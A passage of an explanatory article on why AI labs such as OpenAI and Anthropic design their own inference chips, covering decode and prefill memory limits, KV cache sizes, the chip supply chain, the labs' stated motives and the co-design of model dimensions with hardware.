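# Why AI labs design their own inference chips: co-design with model research and the confidentiality of model architectures

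## What is an inference chip, and who designs the ones AI labs use?

An inference chip is a processor for running trained AI models. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers on which its behaviour depends. Inference happens afterwards, each time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives a coding agent a task. Both run on accelerators, which are processors specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the best-known alternative.

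AI labs, the companies that develop large language models, long bought or rented their accelerators, but several now design their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, unveiled its first inference chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed in August that it was building a chip team. Cost and scarcity explain part of this, as they would for any large buyer, but two other arguments are specific to labs. A lab that designs its own chip can choose the features of the model, the software and the chip together, which engineers call co-design. It also doesn't have to tell an outside chip company how its unreleased models work. Both arguments depend on what a chip has to do for a given model and on how many other companies help make it.

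Chips designed only for language-model inference are recent. At the start of 2026, Ma and Patterson observed in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for this purpose. The inference versions were training systems with fewer chips or a smaller chip. Google changed that in April by splitting its eighth TPU generation into a training chip, the TPU 8t, and an inference chip, the TPU 8i. This was the TPU programme's first such split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*.

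### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which incorporates information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which typically holds most of the weights.

Suppose a user pastes in a document of 4,000 tokens and asks for a summary. In the first phase, called prefill, the chip processes all 4,000 tokens through the layers together. For every token, each attention block computes a key and a value, two sets of numbers used to process later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. Prefill ends when the chip produces the first token of the summary.

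In the next phase, decode, the model produces the rest of the summary one token at a time, and it cannot start on a token until it has the previous one. For each token, the chip has to read the weights and the whole KV cache from memory, do a little arithmetic with them, and add the new token's keys and values to the cache. A 500-token summary takes about 500 such rounds.

The two phases strain different parts of the chip. Engineers show this with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare the whole range of accelerators. Let P be the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second) and I the arithmetic intensity of the task (the operations it performs per byte it reads). Then

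attainable rate = min(P, B × I)

and the two limits meet where I = P / B. Below that point memory sets the pace, and above it arithmetic does.

The TPU 8i has a peak rate of 10.1 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of about 8.6 terabytes per second, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Arithmetic therefore limits its speed only when a workload needs more than about 1,170 operations per byte read. A model with 70 billion four-bit weights takes up 35 gigabytes. Decoding for a single user uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 4 operations per byte. For each token, reading the weights takes about 4 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 14 microseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user can get at most about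 245 tokens per second.

In prefill, the chip reads the weights once for all 4,000 tokens, which raises the intensity to about 16,000 operations per byte. The arithmetic now takes about 55 milliseconds, so the 4 milliseconds of reading hardly matter. These ideal figures leave out the attention calculation and the KV cache, but the gap between the phases is so wide that including them would not change the conclusion.

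Operators narrow the gap by batching. They serve many users at once, so that a single reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. On the figures above, about 290 simultaneous users would bring the TPU 8i into balance. The KV cache gets in the way. Patel and Singh give its size in bytes, for one request and 16-bit numbers, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

where the first 2 counts keys and values and the last is the number of bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. That makes about a third of a megabyte per token, 1.3 gigabytes for a context of 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of 128,000. The 290 users with 4,000 tokens each would need close to 390 gigabytes for their caches alone, and the TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of memory beside the processor. Batching does not speed up the reading of the caches either,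 since each belongs to one request. Bandwidth limits attention during decode however large the batch is. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) reports the same trade-off for three models in batches of 1 to 64: larger batches raised arithmetic intensity and also the demand for memory.

Most large accelerators therefore rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor in the same package. One stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, delivers 2,048 gigabytes per second according to Ma and Patterson's table, compared with 51 for an ordinary DDR5 server module. HBM is also expensive. Ma and Patterson find that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025. Processor speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold,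 while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

The alternative is SRAM, memory on the processor itself, which is much faster but holds much less data. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of it, about 1% of what the 35-gigabyte model needs. The start-ups Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling very large chips with SRAM. According to Ma and Patterson, language models outgrew those chips, and both companies had to add external memory.

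Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These figures come from an older manufacturing process and indicate only the order of magnitude. Because the gap is so large, a chip's performance per watt, the inference work it does per unit of electrical power, depends heavily on how often and how far it moves data.

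Software controls much of that movement. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation of the model, such as attention, on a particular chip. *PackInfer* (2026) describes how an attention kernel on a GPU divides the work into blocks and moves the data for each block from HBM into SRAM. The best kernels keep intermediate results in SRAM, which avoids a lot of traffic between SRAM and HBM. A kernel written for one chip generally won't run well on another. OpenAI acknowledges in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that every new model family still requires new kernels.

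Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer has many feed-forward sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model from the French lab Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has 256 experts. The design saves arithmetic but not memory capacity, because the next token may need any expert, so all of them must stay loaded. The experts of a large model are spread over many chips, so tokens have to cross the network in layer after layer. They travel in small, frequent messages, for which Ma and Patterson consider delay more important than bandwidth. Much of an inference chip's design therefore concerns memory and networking.

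### From architecture to a working rack

Chip design begins with the architecture, when engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats they will handle, how much memory will surround them, and how chips will connect to one another. Knowledge of a lab's models matters most directly at this stage. Next comes logic design, when engineers turn the specification into code, called RTL, that defines what every circuit does in every clock cycle. Verification engineers simulate this code to find mistakes. Most teams license some standard blocks, such as the circuits that connect to memory, from specialist vendors instead of writing everything themselves.

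Physical implementation turns the chip's logic into a physical layout. Engineers use design software to place the circuits, route the wires between them and check that signals arrive in time. The work takes long experience with a particular factory's process, and AI labs usually hire a company such as Broadcom or MediaTek to do it. The finished design then goes to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. A serious error found afterwards can force the team to revise the design and tape it out again.

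The chips are nearly always manufactured by a separate company, called a foundry. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Samsung also makes them, and Intel is trying to catch up. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced lithography machines that these factories need. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* points out that companies with their own designs still compete with Nvidia's customers for the same foundry capacity, packaging and HBM.

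In packaging, the foundry or a specialist packaging and test company joins the processor and its HBM stacks on a common base. A systems manufacturer then builds the boards and racks, with their power supply, cooling and network switches. The chips also need software: the kernels, and the serving system that distributes requests across the chips. Programmers can start writing it before any chips exist by using a simulator.

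OpenAI's Jalapeño chip shows how companies divide the work. According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom did the silicon implementation and supplied the networking chips, and the Canadian manufacturer Celestica contributed boards and racks. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the design taped out in November 2025, that TSMC makes the main die, and that the HBM4 memory probably comes from Samsung. It also reports that a rack holds 128 of the chips and that OpenAI writes the kernels in its own programming language, Gluon.

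Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months as a fast pace for taking a chip of this class from concept to tape-out, when the design goes to the foundry. OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about sixteen from the first hiring. Shan and colleagues expect most of the chip's early production at the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out.

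### Four ways to obtain a chip

No AI lab manufactures its own advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory, so how "in-house" a chip is depends on who controls its architecture and who does the work between architecture and tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacturing.

The simplest option for an AI lab is to buy merchant chips, which companies such as Nvidia and AMD design and sell to many customers. The vendor develops the chip from architecture to finished product and supplies the basic software, and the lab adapts its kernels to the chip. OpenAI relied almost exclusively on Nvidia chips until it recently added Cerebras chips for inference, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

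A lab can also rent chips that a cloud company has designed for its own data centres, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* reports that Anthropic runs Claude on both, and on hardware from Nvidia and AMD. A TPU is therefore an in-house chip for Google but an outside chip for Anthropic. A lab that rents chips may also work with the companies that supply them. In a job listing of August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes itself as working "from the chip level up" with its silicon partners.

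In the third arrangement, the lab designs the architecture and a partner implements it. Jalapeño and Google's TPUs are both examples. Broadcom has been Google's partner since the TPU programme began. Google has since added MediaTek, which reportedly leads on the TPU 8i. According to Jon Peddie Research, Google keeps control of the architecture.

It is often hard to tell from outside how much of a chip the lab designs itself. *报道：Meta自研AI芯片“Iris”计划9月量产，2027年算力拟翻倍至14吉瓦*, a July 2026 article by 李 relaying a Reuters report, says that Meta is designing its Iris chip entirely by itself, but also that Broadcom is supporting the design phase. Similarly, Anthropic's listing for a *Technical Program Manager, Silicon* says the company will take "design authority" over its hardware, but also calls the programme deliberately "partner-heavy".

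In the fourth arrangement, a company does both the logic and the physical design itself and buys little more than manufacturing, memory and packaging. Nvidia broadly works this way, as does Apple for its phone processors. Google may be moving partly towards it. Wccftech reports a tipster's unconfirmed claim that Google is designing the main die of a future TPU itself. According to that claim, MediaTek would still do the physical design, so the chip would fall between the third and fourth arrangements.

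Most of the companies with chip projects still use Nvidia's GPUs alongside their own designs, and their projects are at very different stages. Anthropic had a chip team of 15 people in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering*. Rijo's *Explaining MTIA* (2026) notes that Meta's MTIA family, which includes Iris, mainly runs the ranking and recommendation models behind its feeds and advertisements. IBM's *The great AI chip rush* reports that Microsoft is developing its Maia chips for its own cloud services. DeepSeek is reportedly working on a chip, and Mistral's chief executive has said that the company is considering one.

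| Company | Chips from others | Own accelerator | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia, Cerebras | Jalapeño, with Broadcom | Tests on samples; OpenAI plans first deployment by the end of the year | OpenAI, Axios |
| Anthropic | Google, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD | No chip announced | Design team at work; reported talks with Samsung about manufacture | The Next Web, EconoTimes |
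| Google | Nvidia | TPU 8i, reportedly with MediaTek | Announced in April, with operation due later in 2026 | heise online, Axios |
| Meta | Nvidia | MTIA family, with Broadcom | Reported plan to start production of Iris in September | Rijo, 李 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | Maia family | Development for its own cloud services | IBM, Axios |
| Amazon | Nvidia | Trainium family | Trainium3 shipping since December 2025 | Patel and Singh, Axios |

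## What reasons do the labs themselves give?

In September 2026 Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, told Ben Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, that the project started after Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, decided that infrastructure would set AI companies apart. They wanted to see how far OpenAI could lower the cost of inference, and of computing generally. They had already talked to many chip start-ups before they came to Ho. OpenAI's executives have given several other reasons, some more convincing than others.

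### Cost and electricity

A lab can lower the cost of inference by buying cheaper chips or by getting more output from the same power supply, and OpenAI talks more about power. In a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released with Broadcom on 13 October 2025, Altman said the company wanted as much intelligence as it could get from each unit of energy, because energy would at some point become the limit. The first claim in OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of Jalapeño was also about performance per watt. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI is already short of data-centre power, though not of money or floor space.

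A watt is one joule per second, so a site that draws P watts and gets e tokens out of each joule produces P × e tokens per second. The site's power supply fixes P, and expanding that supply usually takes longer than installing new chips. If e rises by 10%, so does the number of tokens the site can sell. A cheaper chip with the same e would cut the lab's costs but wouldn't let it serve more customers.

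In the podcast, Altman said he expected OpenAI to end 2025 with a little over 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, and that recent partnerships would take it close to 30. The agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts. A 10% gain in tokens per joule across those 10 gigawatts would produce as many extra tokens as adding another gigawatt, which is nearly half the capacity Altman expected at the end of 2025.

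But Nvidia also pursues efficiency. According to Shan and colleagues, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the Computex trade fair in 2026 that throughput per watt is revenue for a customer with a fixed gigawatt of power. So efficiency is a reason for a lab to design its own chip only if that chip can be more efficient than Nvidia's. OpenAI thinks Jalapeño can be, because it only has to do inference and because OpenAI knows its workload better than a vendor does.

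Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in the same podcast that specialising helps because a training chip needs more arithmetic and networking, while an inference chip should have more memory and faster access to it relative to its arithmetic. That balance suits decode. Altman said that GPUs' flexibility helps fast research, and that a chip built for one workload becomes attractive only as OpenAI grows more confident about what its future models will look like.

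OpenAI (2025) said that designing its own chips would let it build into the hardware what it had learned from developing models. In June 2026 it said that its roadmap of models, kernels and serving systems had informed the design, and Ho credited close work with the company's researchers. Many people took this to mean that the chip was tailored to OpenAI's own models. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026), for instance, said that AI companies can design chips to work particularly well with their own models.

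Shan and colleagues think this is wrong about Jalapeño. They describe it as a general inference chip and trace the misunderstanding to a few throwaway comments from OpenAI. Altman had called it "specific for our workloads" in 2025, but the June announcement said it would work with all large language models. Brockman came closest to reconciling the two in Stratechery's September 2026 interview, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the in-house programme could aim at where OpenAI thought the technology was going, as well as at what OpenAI itself was doing. If so, OpenAI used its roadmap mainly to forecast how language models in general would develop, and was betting that it could do this better than a chip vendor.

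### The start-ups that didn't listen

In the OpenAI podcast, Brockman explained why OpenAI stopped relying on vendors to act on its forecasts. He said that in its first two years the company paid little attention to computing power and expected progress to come from ideas. In 2017 it found that its best results came from scale. When it doubled the scale of its system for playing the video game Dota 2, the system became about twice as good. OpenAI then began to follow the chip market, where several start-ups were working on designs very different from GPUs. OpenAI gave them a lot of feedback on where models were heading and what shape of model their chips should suit. "And honestly, a lot of them just didn't listen to us," Brockman said. He found this frustrating because OpenAI could only try to influence other companies' roadmaps.

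Brockman gave Stratechery a milder version in 2026. He said OpenAI has been in contact with nearly every hardware start-up and vendor since 2017. Only some take its advice, and while some have become close partners, others don't really want to talk. He called it "very freeing" to have an in-house chip programme and go directly to the design that OpenAI thinks is best.

A lab can therefore tell a chip company what it expects and still not get the chip it wants. Brockman doesn't give the start-ups' side, but a start-up may have the money for only one or two designs, and it bears the loss if it builds one around a lab's forecast that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI also had little to offer in return. The first of its computing clusters whose power Altman can remember drew 2 megawatts, a five-thousandth of what it now plans with Broadcom. A lab that designs its own chip takes on the risk of a wrong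 forecast, but also keeps the gain if the forecast is right.

It is hard to judge whether the start-ups were wrong to ignore OpenAI's advice, since Brockman doesn't name them or say what the advice was. He also concedes that in 2017 it was hard to foresee the market five or ten years ahead, and he credits Nvidia and AMD with keeping the GPU dominant.

The story is also a weaker argument for an in-house chip now than it would have been in 2017, because a customer planning gigawatts of computing capacity can expect vendors to listen. Huang was already offering to build custom chips for customers in February 2024, according to TechPowerUp (2024). But placing a large order doesn't give a customer the experience of having built a chip. Brockman argues that this experience makes OpenAI a better partner for the vendors it still depends on, because a company that has built a chip gives better advice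 than one that hasn't. His example is the use of AI models in chip design, which OpenAI tried on Jalapeño and now wants to bring to other hardware companies.

### Suppliers and investors

Designing its own chip can also help a lab pay less for the chips it still buys. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI Wants to End Reliance on NVIDIA Chips*, relayed a February 2025 Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that people inside OpenAI saw the project as a way to strengthen the company's negotiating position with other chip suppliers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said much the same publicly in August 2026. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) summed up the company's approach to computing as "Build for breadth, own for leverage". She described Jalapeño as a credible alternative to other companies' accelerators, and wrote that keeping credible choices open helps OpenAI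 maintain "pricing discipline".

A supplier can charge more when its customer has no alternative. A lab with a working chip of its own can turn down a bad offer for at least part of its demand, which helps it negotiate a lower price for GPUs. Comparing Jalapeño with a GPU won't show this saving. It also depends on the supplier believing that the lab could use its own chip instead. At the time of the Reuters report, OpenAI's chip team had about 40 people and no finished design, but Friar could later point to working silicon.

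Even so, OpenAI has limited leverage over its suppliers for now, because it needs their chips and will take all it can get. Jalapeño isn't a training chip, and Ho told Axios in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) that OpenAI also needs Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. He ruled out selling Jalapeño to others because OpenAI's own demand is so large. Brockman calls Nvidia the company's preferred partner and says OpenAI is "leaning in even more" with it.

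OpenAI's executives and partners often sum up these reasons as control. Ho told Axios in June 2026 that Jalapeño gives the company "full stack control". Friar wrote of control over how OpenAI's models run and over the economics of serving them. Tan went further, telling Axios that companies shouldn't rely on somebody else's GPU for something so important. In the 2025 podcast, he said that a company with its own chips controls its own destiny. But Broadcom is paid to help companies build such chips, so Tan has a financial interest in recommending them.

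Anthropic has said much less. In April 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) cited three people who said that the company was exploring designing its own chips during a shortage of AI chips. It had no dedicated team and might still have decided only to buy chips. When Anthropic confirmed the project on 5 August, Reuters again presented it as a response to the shortage, but The Next Web reported a different explanation from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said that the company would design chips and models together so that Claude could run faster and more efficiently "at the scale our customers need". In its job listing, Anthropic calls hardware one of its most direct levers on "capability, cost, and reliability".

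In-house chips compete with Nvidia's for the same factories and memory, so the chip shortage is a less obvious reason to design them. A lab may get its own allocation from suppliers, but that doesn't increase their total capacity. Efficiency helps more directly, since a lab that gets more tokens out of each chip needs fewer chips.

A less flattering explanation is that chip programmes help to impress investors. AI labs need enormous amounts of capital, and long before a chip saves any money, it can give investors a reason to expect lower costs. The timing of OpenAI's announcements gives this some support. OpenAI and Broadcom announced their 10-gigawatt deployment in October 2025, a month before the design taped out, when the agreement was still a term sheet. Friar's essay, published on the same day as the first benchmark results, describes a cycle that a finance chief would want investors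 to believe in, where better technology improves the company's economics and better economics pay for more technology.

OpenAI's chip exists, and the work on it seems too extensive to be only for appearances. Shan and colleagues visited OpenAI's laboratory partly to see how real the chip was, and they watched it run benchmarks on several open models. OpenAI's engineers also showed them the 1993 video game Doom running on it at 36 frames per second. Axios reports that a second generation is well into development and that plans for a third are taking shape.

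This shows that the chip exists, but not that OpenAI will deploy 10 gigawatts of them. OpenAI supplied the performance figures, and the chips in its laboratory were engineering samples. In August it expected to have only a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026. Investors may still be part of the audience, since they should find a working chip more persuasive than a term sheet. OpenAI can want both cheaper inference and a good story for its next financing.

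### Is secrecy one of the reasons?

In these interviews, announcements and job listings, no one from OpenAI or Anthropic says that the company is designing a chip to keep its model architectures secret. They talk about cost, power, speed and control. The closest to an exception is Brockman's remark in the OpenAI podcast that an in-house chip makes sense for something OpenAI can see coming but finds hard to work on through other partners. This could be read to mean that OpenAI would rather not tell those partners what is coming. But in the story Brockman told about the start-ups a couple of minutes later, the difficulty was that OpenAI had told them and they hadn't acted on it.

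In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said OpenAI wasn't discussing the size and architecture of Astra, its new model. The interviewer later asked whether Jalapeño mattered for any reason beyond saving money. This would have been a natural place to bring up confidentiality, but Brockman talked instead about vendors who don't take advice.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, comes somewhat closer than the labs do to giving confidentiality as a reason. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Western labs fit their models closely to their hardware but don't tell people how. For example, OpenAI never disclosed the sizes of the matrices in GPT-4o or how sparse the model was, meaning how small a share of its weights it uses for each token. A chip designer would want these details, so the labs do have something to protect, but Patel doesn't say that they design chips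 to protect it.

A blog post by the software company MindStudio says one benefit of a custom chip is that a company can "keep proprietary optimizations closer to the metal", which could refer to speed as easily as to secrecy. When Huang offered custom chips in 2024, he invited customers to share their secrets with Nvidia, saying they could extend its architecture with "their proprietary information".

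Secrecy is therefore an inferred motive. Labs keep their architectures confidential, and a lab that designs its own chip can tell merchant chip companies less about them, so secrecy seems a natural part of the attraction. The labs' silence is only weak evidence against this, because OpenAI, for example, still depends on Nvidia and would gain nothing by announcing that it doesn't trust Nvidia with its plans.

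Brockman's account of the start-ups is better evidence, because it shows OpenAI volunteering its view of future models to chip companies for nine years. OpenAI is unlikely to have done so if leaks had been its main worry. But a lab can describe the rough shape of future models to a vendor without revealing the exact dimensions of the next one, and Brockman doesn't say how much detail OpenAI gave.

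## How do a model and the chip it runs on shape each other?

A vendor that knows only the rough shape of future models can still build a good inference chip, but some inefficiencies depend on a model's exact dimensions. A chip does its arithmetic in blocks of a fixed size, reads memory at a fixed rate and exchanges data with other chips over links of fixed speed. A model's designers choose its matrix sizes, number of experts and attention method, and choices that fit the chip poorly can leave much of it idle. A lab can adapt its next model to the chips it already has, which takes months, or design a chip to suit its models, which takes years.

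### Matrix sizes and the matrix unit

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying large matrices. Google's TPUs do this in a square grid of cells that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. The grid is 256 by 256 in the Trillium and Ironwood generations and 128 by 128 in older ones, according to *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, a guide for users of Google's MaxText training software. The chip splits larger matrices into tiles of that size. If the model's width isn't a multiple of the tile's width, zeros fill the rest of the last tile, and that tile takes as long to process as a full one.

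For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, each with a width of 2,880. That width is 11.25 times 256, so a 256-wide unit has to process 12 tiles, or 3,072 columns, and the model fills 93.75% of them. A 128-wide unit processes 23 tiles, or 2,944 columns, and the model fills about 98%. A 64-wide unit would have no unused columns, since 2,880 is exactly 45 times 64.

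Padding affects both dimensions of a matrix. The model card's parameter counts imply that the experts inside gpt-oss-120b are also about 2,880 wide, so an expert's matrices fill 0.9375 × 0.9375, or 88%, of the tiles on a 256-wide unit. Someone designing the model for that unit could have chosen a width of 3,072 and fit 14% more weights in each matrix for the same arithmetic time. The loss matters most in prefill, where arithmetic limits speed. It matters less in decode with few users, because the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory.

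Attention can waste far more of a chip's computing capacity. It runs in several parallel heads, and each head in gpt-oss is 64 numbers wide. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, a guide on Google's developer forum, warns that heads 64 or 128 numbers wide leave half or more of Ironwood's matrix unit unused when the chip multiplies queries by keys.

Nvidia's GPUs work in smaller tiles, so sizes that don't fit the tiles are easier to avoid, but they slow the chip down just as much. The matrix instruction of the A100, released in 2020, handles blocks of 16 by 8 by 16 numbers. *Why Smaller Is Slower?* (2026) measured the A100's speed on matrices about 4,096 wide and got 160 to 175 trillion operations per second when the sizes were suitable multiples of 8 and 16, but only 50 to 110 trillion when they weren't. Compressing a model to sizes that don't fit can therefore make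 it run slower than the original. The width of gpt-oss, 2,880, is divisible by both 8 and 16, so the model avoids this problem on an A100.

The number of tokens processed at once also has to fit the hardware. Chips from the start-up Tenstorrent usually store data in tiles of 32 by 32, and *Libtt* (2026) points out that a single request in decode fills one row of each tile and leaves 31 empty. To reduce this kind of waste, *SISA* (2026) proposes a 128-by-128 matrix unit that can split into eight slabs, and reports that it runs small batches up to 8.5 times as fast as an undivided unit like a TPU's. The advantage shrinks as the batch grows and disappears above 64 tokens. The extra circuits take up 2.7% of the chip's area, and when the unit is full, its energy-delay product (energy multiplied by time) is about 8% worse. Whether the design is worthwhile therefore depends on the batch sizes a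 lab expects to run. OpenAI also chose to support small matrices in Jalapeño, according to Shan and colleagues.

Changing the model is usually cheaper than changing the chip. MaxText's guide describes a model of about 700 billion weights that used 43.1% of Trillium's peak arithmetic rate in training. Its designers widened the feed-forward blocks, increased the number of query heads from 32 to 128 and cut the layers from 72 to 56, which raised utilisation to 49.8%. But the new model used 123 billion weights per token instead of about 100 billion, so by a rough calculation it processed 6% fewer tokens per second. The change is worthwhile only if the extra weights make the model better, and the guide does not cover model quality.

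### Sparsity and batch size

The batch size that balances a chip's arithmetic and memory also depends on the model. *All About Rooflines*, from Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that with 16-bit weights, the number of operations per byte read roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch. A TPU v5e can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs a batch of about 240 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. An Nvidia H100 needs about 300.

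The same calculation works for a newer chip with four-bit weights. Shan and colleagues give the latest revision of Jalapeño a peak rate of 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, or about 870 operations per byte. With four-bit weights, each token allows 4 operations per byte, so the chip needs about 218 tokens (870 / 4) to keep its arithmetic units busy.

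Sparsity multiplies this number. In each layer, gpt-oss-120b sends a token to 4 of 128 experts, so the average expert receives one token in 32. If every expert is to get 218 tokens, the batch must contain 218 × 32, or about 7,000. More generally,

tokens needed = (P / B) / i × (experts / experts used per token)

where P is the peak arithmetic rate, B the memory bandwidth and i the number of operations per byte of weights that one token allows. A model half as sparse would need only 3,500 tokens on the same chip.

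These figures hold if the chip reaches both of its peak rates, tokens spread evenly over the experts, and each weight takes exactly four bits. The gpt-oss format takes 4.25 bits per weight, which raises the results to about 231 and 7,400. Narrow matrices raise them further, because the chip uses a larger share of its bandwidth for the tokens' own data. In the textbook's example, the threshold almost doubles when the matrices are only 1,024 wide.

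Assuming that the chip reads only weights causes the largest error, because it must also read each user's KV cache. In half of the 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b, attention covers only the last 128 tokens, which keeps the cache small. With 16-bit numbers and a context of 4,000 tokens, the cache still takes up about 150 megabytes per user, or just over a terabyte for 7,000 users. At 15.4 terabytes per second, reading the 65 gigabytes of weights takes about 4 milliseconds, and reading the caches takes about 69. Computation and memory reads would be balanced in the expert layers, but attention would keep the chip waiting for memory most of the time.

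A lab can spread the 7,000 tokens over many chips. With 32 chips and four experts on each, every chip handles attention for about 218 users and sends their tokens to other chips when the experts they need are there. This requires a large group of chips and enough traffic to fill it. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by the Chinese lab StepFun about its own model, puts one decoding installation of DeepSeek-V3 at 320 GPUs. StepFun warns that very sparse models run inefficiently on current hardware, even though they look cheap to run because they use few weights per token.

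### Attention and the KV cache

A smaller KV cache leaves memory for more simultaneous users, which allows the large batches that sparse experts need. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) describes this link between cache size and expert sparsity. DeepSeek's models combine a very small KV cache with very sparse experts.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek fitted a model to its chips. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. To save memory, the model compresses the keys and values of all its attention heads into one short vector per layer, a method called multi-head latent attention. This cuts the KV cache to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a context of 128,000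 tokens, the caches take up 9, 42 and 66 gigabytes respectively.

The compression costs arithmetic, because each head has to do more work on the shared vector. StepFun's paper lists the bytes and the operations for each new token at a context of about 8,000 tokens, and dividing one by the other gives the arithmetic intensity of attention:

| Model | KV cache read | Attention operations | Operations per byte |
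|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 789 MB | 25 billion | 32 |
| Step-3 | 256 MB | 33 billion | 128 |
| Kimi K2 | 288 MB | 74 billion | 256 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 288 MB | 147 billion | 510 |

Batching can't raise a model's ratio of attention operations to bytes read from memory, so this ratio indicates what kind of chip suits the model. An H100 or H800 can do about 600 eight-bit operations per byte read. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is close to that, so its attention uses the chip's arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth about equally. On a cheaper chip with less arithmetic capacity relative to its bandwidth, the same attention method would be limited by arithmetic. StepFun designed Step-3 with a lower ratio so that it would run well on such chips too.

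StepFun tested Step-3 on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. With contexts of 4,000 tokens and a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, Step-3 produced up to 4,039 tokens per second per GPU. That is 1.7 times DeepSeek-V3's 2,324, although the two models use almost the same number of weights per token. Part of the gain comes from StepFun's serving system, which runs attention and the experts on separate GPUs, but the comparison is still good evidence that a lab can gain a lot from co-design without changing the chip. Parameter counts are a poor guide to decoding costs. Qwen3 235B has 65% fewer weights than DeepSeek-V3, but StepFun estimates that it costs only 10% less to decode, even when each model runs on the chip that suits it best.

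DeepSeek has since compressed the cache much further. Its V4 model mixes two attention methods, which *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) describes as compressing the cache by factors of about 4 and 128. Software written for ordinary attention can't manage this mixture well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the lab had to design a new cache layout and a new attention kernel together. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces the cache to 890 bytes per token, according to *Double KV Cache Optimization on Apple Silicon* (2026). Storing the cache in four-bit numbers would only reduce it to about 3,460 bytes per token, and the rest of the saving comes from sharing and reusing cached data within the model.

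The cache shrank from 70 kilobytes in DeepSeek-V3 to less than one in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in less than two years, so a chip designer who had sized the memory for V3's cache would have guessed wrong. The two are different kinds of model, though, so the comparison isn't like-for-like.

### Experts and the network

The traffic between experts on different chips limits how fast a model can answer. Zhao and colleagues work out how fast DeepSeek-V3 could possibly run if each GPU held one expert and handled 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts and consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, the time is

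(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

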